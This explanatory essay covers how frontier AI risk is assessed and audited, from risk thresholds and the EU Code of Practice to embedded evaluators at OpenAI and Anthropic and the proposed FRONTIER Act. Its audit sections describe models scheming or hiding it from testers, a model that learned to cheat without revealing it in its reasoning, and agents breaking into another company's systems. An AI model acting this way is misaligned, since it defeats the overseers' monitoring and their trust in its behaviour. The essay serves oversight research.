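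Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and its operators misread what was happening. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. It was better at identifying how a reactor might fail than at calculating how often it would. Regulators later used its method widely.

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment for general-purpose models in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). An assessor works systematically through a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can act on, so that she doesn't examine only the dangers that come to mind first. She then traces each hazard to the harm it might do to society, estimates how likely and severe that harm is, and records her reasons. Ziosi and colleagues treat this as part of an emerging effort to apply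 established risk management to frontier AI, an effort they say is still fairly limited.

Nuclear analysts could look up how often pumps and valves had failed in service. An AI assessor has no such figures for most of her fault tree, so she should probably use it as the Reactor Safety Study did well, to identify how a disaster could happen and where safeguards are missing. She should put much less trust in the overall probability it produces.

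### How much risk is too much

An assessor who has estimated a risk still needs a threshold to compare the estimate with. A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable probability of harm of a given size. The capability thresholds in companies' frameworks describe what a model can do and don't include the probability of harm.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated chance exceeds one in 5,000 a year. If a regulator made this limit stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an event that killed eight billion people, 160 million times as many, would be about one in 800 billion a year. Nobody intended the British rule for extinction, and counting future generations would make the limit stricter still. But the calculation suggests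 that treating extinction consistently with industrial accidents would require a threshold far below anything an assessor could show that a system meets.

This may be why companies prefer capability thresholds, which they can at least test. But setting a capability threshold still involves a judgement about risk. If a company adds safeguards only when a model can guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen, it has accepted whatever risk comes from a model that can guide a novice through most of them.

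The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has signatories set both a procedure and a standard. It is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. For the most capable models, its Safety and Security chapter has the developer go through these steps:

1. Identify the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, and write scenarios for each.
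2. Analyse them, using tests of the model, information from outside the company, models of how harm could come about, and monitoring after release. The developer then estimates the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words.
3. Compare the results with acceptance criteria that it set beforehand, including tiers of capability and a margin of safety.
4. If the risk is unacceptable, add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then repeat the assessment.

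Because the list is compulsory, a company cannot dismiss loss of control as conjecture and leave it out, as the 1986 American wording might have allowed. Setting the criteria before analysing the risk also follows established practice, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. But the company writes the criteria itself. The EU's AI Office receives a report on the assessment and can question it, and the AI Act provides for fines from August 2026. Europe therefore has a forum for these assessments, but it has not set a common limit on how much risk is acceptable.

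### When the argument itself may be wrong

A limit of one in 800 billion also runs into the problem that Bostrom took from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, whose paper is called *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the assessor's argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The assessor's estimate is only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe *if* her argument is sound. With the figures from the earlier example, an estimate of one in a billion and one in a thousand for both the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one, the formula gives

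P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001.

Nearly all of that comes from the second term, which contains two guesses. The chance of a flaw is easier to guess, because scientists find mistakes in published work and have sometimes been badly wrong about dangerous technology. In 1954 American weapons designers expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, to yield about six megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would stay inert. It reacted, the yield was 15 megatons, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

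The risk if the argument is flawed, P(X|not A), is harder to estimate, because a failed argument provides no information about it. The assessor needs some other reason to think the catastrophe is unlikely. To meet the limit of one in 800 billion with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, she would have to believe that the risk was below about one in 800 million even if her argument was flawed.

A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The second term then falls from one in a million to one in a billion. If the second argument is flawed half the time when the first is, perhaps because both rely on the same test results, the second term falls only to one in two million.

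When people worried that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, physicists had two fairly separate arguments that it was safe. Theory predicted that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. Cosmic rays had also been striking the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, at higher energies than the collider's, and those bodies had survived. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the cosmic ray evidence, because nothing like it has occurred in nature.

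The formula doesn't inflate every risk. With an estimate of one in a hundred and the same two guesses, the total is still almost exactly one in a hundred. But when an assessor reports an extremely small probability, it is usually the probability she would give if she knew she had made no mistakes.

### Who can speak for everyone

Someone has to decide whether to accept a risk even when it can't be calculated precisely. In a hiring or benefits system, the people the system judges have the best claim to a say. *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving affected publics standing in court and a chance to contest both a company's documents and the forum's judgement of them.

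That is harder to arrange when everyone is affected. American federal courts generally require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, and a small chance of dying in a global catastrophe may not qualify. A legislature could create a right to challenge the assessment itself, for instance for omitting a required scenario. Even then, a voter in Kenya or Peru would have little influence over a risk that an American or Chinese company imposed on her.

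Describing the people affected as "everyone" can also obscure important differences between them. Barrett and colleagues point out that catastrophes often fall hardest on disadvantaged people. A pandemic would probably kill more people where hospitals are scarce, and a long power cut would be worst for those who depend on electrical medical equipment. Nurses, farmers and engineers in such places know things about how a disaster would unfold that a risk team in San Francisco may not. For catastrophes short of extinction, participation can therefore improve the forecast as well as make it more legitimate.

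Future generations need someone to represent them. Since 2016 Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who reviews how public bodies consider the long term and makes recommendations, but can't overrule those bodies. Another approach is to ask living people to imagine themselves in the future. *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara et al., 2019) describes a trial of this in the Japanese town of Yahaba. Some residents discussed local policy as themselves and others as if they lived in 2060, and the second group gave more priority to difficult, long-term problems.

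The exercise seems to make people more patient, but nobody can ask the residents of 2060 whether the proxies represented them well. This hardly matters for some questions, since we can safely assume that people who will exist would rather not inherit a ruined world. Extinction is more difficult, because the future people it would affect would never exist. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing someone's existence wrongs or harms anybody, and a commissioner for future generations has no special authority to settle that.

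A representative group of citizens can legitimately decide how much risk to accept for cheaper medicine or faster growth, and whether those who take the risk should also bear the losses. It can't determine how large the risk is by discussing it. Suppose the group would accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in return for large medical benefits, but not a one-in-a-thousand chance. If experts' estimates range from one in ten million to one in a hundred, the group's decision doesn't settle whether a company may proceed. Someone still has to decide which estimates to believe, or what to do while the experts disagree. But the group can set the limit before the assessment begins, so that the company can't choose one after seeing the result.

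## Audits and the access auditors need

Setting a limit on risk in advance does little good unless an auditor can check a company's claim to have stayed within it. How much she can establish depends on what the company lets her see and what she is free to report. Access and freedom to report tend to conflict, because the people who see the most work inside the company and are usually the least free to talk about it.

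An internal auditor is an employee of the company. A contracted auditor is an outsider who works on terms the company has agreed to. An independent auditor needs no invitation from the company, chooses her own questions and publishes what she finds. In the hiring example, the vendor's staff could examine the training data, and a consultancy could examine whatever its contract covered. A university researcher who submitted paired applications would see only the outcomes, but she could publish them immediately.

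### An internal audit in five stages

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a procedure for internal audits. Most of them worked at Google. They argued that outside audits tend to come after a system has already harmed people, and that outsiders rarely see training data or unfinished versions of a model. An internal team can examine both before launch and can recommend abandoning the product. For the hiring program, the five stages would go roughly like this:

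1. *Scoping.* The auditors establish what the program is for, which principles the vendor has promised to follow and whom the program might harm.
2. *Mapping.* They find out who built each part and who can change it, interview those people, and start listing ways the program could fail.
3. *Artifact collection.* They gather the records, such as the model card and the datasheet. If nobody ever wrote a datasheet, they learn something from that too.
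4. *Testing.* They test the program themselves, partly by trying to make it fail, and rank the failures by likelihood and severity.
5. *Reflection.* They compare the results with the vendor's principles, then draw up a plan to fix the problems or advise against launching.

Raji and colleagues recommended a process they called "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and they took much of it from older industries. Aerospace engineers use failure modes and effects analysis to work out how each part of a design could fail and what would follow. Makers of medical devices in the United States must keep a design history file, which records how they identified and controlled risks at every stage. The fairness audit was therefore partly a safety tool from the start, so using it on dangerous systems is a smaller change than it may seem.

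The obvious weakness of internal auditing is that the auditors work for the company they audit. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Closing the AI Accountability Gap", led Google's AI ethics team. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, saying that she had broken its rules on confidential files.

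### Retesting the face classifiers

Independent auditors can't order a company to change anything, but they can embarrass it. In *Actionable Auditing*, published in 2019, Raji and Buolamwini examined whether this works. They took the portraits of members of parliament from *Gender Shades* and, in August 2018, tested the three companies which that study had named. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which it had not. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

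| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Amazon's program made about as many mistakes on darker-skinned women as the worst of the three had made before its update, and none on lighter-skinned men.

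This is good evidence that naming companies matters, but it wasn't an experiment, because nobody chose at random which companies to name. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they may have improved too. The named companies also knew which photographs the researchers used, so they might have done worse on new ones. But it would be a strange coincidence if all three had independently fixed the same problem in the same few months.

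The researchers needed no help from the companies because the case suited outside testing unusually well. Anyone could buy access to the programs. The right answer for each photograph was known, so the researchers could identify mistakes from the outputs alone, and 1,270 portraits were enough to reveal a gap of 20 or 30 percentage points. The programs also could not detect an audit. After the results were published, the companies could correct the fault, and customers could switch to other programs in the meantime.

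### Safe harbours for outside researchers

Even this kind of audit carries legal risk, because companies' terms of service often forbid the methods it needs. American researchers who planned to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious profiles went to court because they feared prosecution under the federal anti-hacking law. In 2020 a judge ruled that breaking a website's terms was not in itself a crime under that law. A company can still sue researchers or block their access. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the platform, saying they had collected data without permission.

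A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research done in good faith. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer researchers two, one against legal action and one against account suspension. In return, researchers would follow rules such as reporting a flaw privately before publishing it.

The second promise matters because an auditor who sends a model 300 requests for help with a biological weapon looks exactly like an attacker, and a company with good monitoring would ban her after a few attempts. She could then say little about how the safeguards hold up against a patient attacker. But a safe harbour that anyone could claim would protect attackers too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore want protection to depend on whether the auditor follows established good practice, and want to avoid a gap in liability.

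A safe harbour only lets outsiders keep doing what they can already do, and much of the evidence relevant to catastrophic risk is unavailable to them.

### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

Financial auditors faced a similar problem when companies began to computerise their accounts in the 1950s. Raji and colleagues recount that auditors kept using manual procedures, which they called auditing "around the computer". In 1973, it emerged that staff at the Equity Funding Corporation had invented tens of thousands of life insurance policies and used computers to help produce the records. Scandals like this increased the pressure to audit the computer systems themselves.

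In 2024 Casper and colleagues made a comparable case for AI in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They distinguished three main kinds of access. The last column applies each of them to the earlier example of a model that refused all 300 hazardous requests:

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it could add to the 300 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers | More requests, with new wordings and tricks |
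| White-box | Examine and alter the model's internal workings, or train it further | Whether the model seemed to suspect a test, and what it could tell an attacker once its refusals were gone |
| Outside-the-box | See how the company built, tested and deployed the model, including code, data and internal results | Whether the company trained the model on similar requests, and what other tests found |

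White-box access helps with several problems that weaken capability tests. An auditor can use a model's internal activity to search for requests that make it fail, which is much faster than guessing. She can also retrain the model to see whether an ability is absent or only hidden. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because of evaluation awareness.

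Outside-the-box access protects against the simpler problem of a company choosing which results to show. If a safeguard passes a noisy test half the time, a company that runs the test four times has about a 94% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.5⁴) and could report only that one. An auditor with black-box access might also pass the safeguard, but one who can read the complete log would see the failures.

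In practice, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time, all of which make their results less reliable. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

Companies have a legitimate reason to hesitate to give auditors access, because somebody might steal the model's weights. Attackers may target auditors too. METR, the nonprofit formerly called ARC Evals, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies could reduce the risk by letting auditors run their analyses on company computers without holding the weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) discuss threats to such remote evaluations and technical safeguards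 against them.

Auditors also have secrets to protect, such as test questions that the company could train its model on if it saw them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Position* that outside evaluation can't work well without "mutual privacy", which means keeping both the company's and the auditor's information safe.

### Looking at a model before it is finished

Evaluators have traditionally tested a model shortly before its release, which Apollo Research argues may be too late. Apollo is mainly worried about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developers never intended. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. According to Apollo, a tester can find evidence that a checkpoint is scheming unless it both hides its actions skillfully enough and conceals its reasoning.

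A model might scheme clumsily at one stage of training, then become better at hiding it. Testers with access to checkpoints from that stage might catch scheming that they would miss in the final version. This argument assumes that scheming is much easier to detect during training than afterwards, which is plausible but unproven. Apollo concedes that testing either the checkpoints or the final version would fail if a model could hide its scheming throughout training.

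An auditor also needs to know what the company did about earlier warnings. In 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a model penalised for writing about cheating in its reasoning could learn to cheat without writing about it. If the final model shows no signs of cheating, training may therefore have stopped the cheating or only made it harder to detect.

AI systems can also be dangerous while companies are using them internally. Apollo Research points out that companies will probably use their most advanced systems internally for long periods before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Companies have strong commercial reasons for this internal use, because a model that can do AI research speeds up work on its successor. A test before public release would come after this period, and systems that are never released would not get one.

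METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) similarly argues that testing before release is probably necessary, since it can prevent harms such as the mass spread of knowledge about weapons, but not enough to ensure safety. It also describes training a model as much less reversible than using one. A company can stop using a dangerous model in an afternoon, but the model still exists and somebody could steal it. METR therefore wants companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it and to test for dangerous abilities earlier.

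### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much the auditors took on trust. They want auditors to examine a whole company instead of one model at a time, and to cover the company's security, its internal use of models and how it makes decisions about safety.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. Their near-term goal for the leading companies is AAL-2, where auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the organisation. At the upper levels, auditors assume still less, and at AAL-4 they could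 rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) illustrates what auditors with a low level of access take on trust. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts, answered questions in writing and made staff available for interviews, which gave METR far more information than the public had. METR still had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and its methods would not have worked against a company that was trying to mislead it.

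Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. AAL-4 is so hard because an auditor would have to confirm that the model she tested is the one the company uses, that the logs are complete, and that nobody is training another model in a data centre she doesn't know about. Neither a visit nor documents can establish any of this, because the company could have prepared both. She would need records that the company can't alter, and ways to analyse material too secret for her to see. Researchers are developing both, but nobody has shown that these tools work across a frontier company. Brundage and colleagues recommend funding this research and running early pilots.

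Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they stand to gain if audits spread. That is no reason to reject the scheme, and the paper is fairly frank about how little auditors can currently guarantee. Like a safety case, an audit finding would have to be withdrawn when the conditions it depends on change, which can happen within weeks.

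### The first evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access to its internal models, records or staff. The idea spread quickly in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring in such evaluators. Later that month, according to NPR, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

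In a small trial from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers saw internal code and documentation, worked under escort, and used devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public.

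In October Anthropic went much further, giving six METR researchers company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

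The last exception could matter, since a model's architecture can affect how much of its reasoning anyone can read. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. The six evaluators work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

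Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of access that Anthropic gives evaluators. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish them. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and may publish without approval. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, also has an employee's access.

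OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November, with four organisations. Apollo's part is the best documented. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its terms, under which six people will spend four months examining four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
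- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about it, that reasoning would be detectable.

Together, these cover the stages that a test just before release would miss. For the first claim, Apollo will see selected checkpoints, training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training, which should help it judge whether a problem is gone or just no longer visible.

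The other three organisations have different tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and will set its own priorities within agreed limits. METR and OpenAI also plan a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Transluce also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses the results when deciding whether to release a model. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

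The table compares the three arrangements whose terms are clearest:

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Two people for three weeks | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | The system for monitoring agents | Risks, incidents and safety practices generally | Four claims, for agreed models and periods |
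| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague, apart from the excluded categories | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Sensitive information | Narrow categories, set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | A broad summary, with no right to disclose redactions independently | No veto, and METR may say whether redactions were justified | Two reports, which may explain how redactions affect the conclusions |

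### Objections and replies

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". The critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say that the November terms fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

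Auditors need contact with staff, who may know about things the auditors have missed. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about the company might well give up at that point. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

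OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The reply is partly fair, since these are voluntary pilots. But Anthropic had agreed to broader terms a month earlier, so the lack of standards can't fully explain OpenAI's narrower ones. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access and disclosure.

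Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure behind them. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he said, and he expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. The comparison also fails because Anthropic invited METR voluntarily, whereas a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

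The company has also named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the company and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

### What METR learned about Anthropic's pace

The fullest public result of inside access so far is a study METR published on 5 November, from a separate project that began before the embedded programme. It examines how fast Anthropic is improving its models and how much of that speed comes from AI. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and let it interview employees.

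METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the earlier rate. On benchmarks, they appeared to have gained as much in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase, although its team had some disagreements.

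Outsiders without inside access would have struggled to reach this conclusion. As Mowshowitz notes, someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed except for a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to maintain. Inside access also helped outsiders hold Anthropic to its own rules. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, said the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

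An earlier METR review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), examined Anthropic's February 2026 report on the catastrophic risk from models that automate research. That report also relied heavily on non-public evidence, including an internal survey on the use of Anthropic's models, and gave only a summary of the survey's results. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of the public report. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version along the lines that the review anticipated.

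In November the missing evidence was more important. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might stop development from accelerating further, and its redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the speedup. METR said the redacted material included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Readers know that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but they can't check its reasoning. For catastrophic risk, that reasoning is probably what they most need, because it bears on how much time is left to prepare.

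Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions, and that many of them matched his. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the danger worse. He also said Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against its policy.

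The concern about a roadmap is serious, and it has no real equivalent in bias testing, where publishing the error rates for darker-skinned women did not help anyone build a more harmful system. But it is a reason to withhold the analysis from competitors and the public, not from a regulator. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could then read the analysis of bottlenecks and say whether it supports METR's conclusion.

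## Who pays auditors and what happens after a bad finding

Embedded evaluators work at frontier companies by invitation. Since July 2023, however, a New York City law has required bias audits of certain hiring software used by employers. The city's experience is the best evidence so far of what happens when an AI audit becomes compulsory.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks candidates and substantially helps an employer decide whom to hire or promote. Before using the software, the employer needs a bias audit done by an independent auditor within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a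 first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use without an audit is a separate violation.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not say whether the employers without them were breaking the law. The city's rules cover a program only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than anything else, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters also read the CVs can decide that the law doesn't apply, and outsiders can't see how much weight the score had.

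Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.80. The programs may have been fair, or employers that received bad results may have decided the law did not cover them and published nothing.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law's rules also largely let auditors decide what access and evidence they need, and that employers may leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose the choice. Suppose the earlier hiring program, which had an impact ratio of 0.70, selected 30 of 50 applicants from one group and 14 of 50 from the other in the first half of the year, then 30 of 50 and 28 of 50 in the second. An audit that left out the first half would report a ratio of 0.93.

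Auditors themselves have complained about the law. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and heard that auditors struggled to get data and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The researchers concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) also identified problems with the law's metrics, its coverage of demographic groups and the reliability of the data. Their company, Eticas, built software for these audits, so it had little commercial reason to criticize the law.

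Enforcement was weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

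Even perfect enforcement of Local Law 144 would only have produced more published audits. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose program has a ratio of 0.50 complies once it posts the figure. Other laws forbid discrimination, and a rejected applicant might cite the audit in court, but that risk gives the employer another reason to decide that Local Law 144 doesn't cover it.

Some of these difficulties are common in AI auditing generally. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 audit practitioners for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), and only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same program, with no agreed way to decide between them. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and catalogued 390 audit tools.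 Many of the tools helped people evaluate a system or manage standards, but far fewer helped them discover harms, communicate the results or press for changes afterwards.

### The same faults in frontier audits

Lawmakers have since proposed or passed several schemes for auditing frontier developers. From 2028, Illinois will require an independent auditor to check every year whether frontier developers follow the state's safety rules. It is the first state to require this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let developers volunteer for certification by state-approved private bodies in return for a defence against some injury lawsuits. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require auditors to enrol with the state and would let the public report their misconduct.

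The most detailed scheme is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes two tiers of audited companies, based on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that six companies promised in the White House Accord of September 2026 to have both internal and external auditors assess safety.

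| Scheme | Who gets audited | By whom | Against what | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employers that accept that the law covers their software | An independent auditor | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | The employer publishes the figures |
| SB 813 (2025 version) | Developers that volunteer | A private body approved by the state | That body's approved plan | The developer can lose its certificate and legal defence |
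| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A third party with no financial interest in the company | The company's own safety framework | The company publishes a redacted report, and may be fined for breaking its framework |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | A licensed private verifier | Whether the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | The verifier recommends corrections, and must alert the government if catastrophe is imminent |
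| White House Accord | The six signatories | Internal and external auditors | No legal standard | No legal penalty |

The FRONTIER Act defines fairly well who is covered. Its thresholds are numerical, and it applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company can't escape by saying that its staff also use their own judgement. Companies supply the figures themselves, but one that has spent $10 billion on AI is hard to overlook. The Accord has New York's fault in a more extreme form, because a company that doesn't want an audit can decline to sign.

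The standard that auditors check against is more of a problem. New York's is too narrow, and a frontier company largely writes its own. Suppose a company's framework promises a test for help with biological weapons before each release. An auditor can confirm that the test took place, but the company would have kept its promise even if the test consisted of 50 written questions. The FRONTIER Act would limit this freedom by having a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for frameworks.

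For the largest companies, the bill also sets a standard that they don't write themselves. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) calls risk mitigation acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. One way to compare them is to value lives in dollars, and American agencies often value a life saved at a little over $10 million. At $10 million each, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, so a model with a trillion dollars of expected benefits could pass with a one in 80,000 chance of killing everyone. That chance is ten million times the limit of one in 800 billion a year that comes from scaling up Britain's rule for industrial accidents. The bill doesn't require valuing lives this way, and a verifier might reasonably refuse to do it.

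### What a bad finding would trigger

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier who decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding. Each violation can cost up to $10 million per day.

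The order is a real consequence, and it can come before the harm, as a remedy for catastrophe must. It also covers internal use, which a ban on release would not. But if the developer demands a hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order. After Piper Alpha, Britain instead made the operator show that its platform was safe enough. Evidence about AI is usually thin, so whoever bears the burden of proof will often lose.

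Most bad findings would probably be less dramatic. A verifier might conclude that a company's monitoring is inadequate, though no disaster is near, and recommend changes. The July bill anticipates that the company might not make them. In November, Trahan outlined revisions that would largely address this problem by letting federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards.

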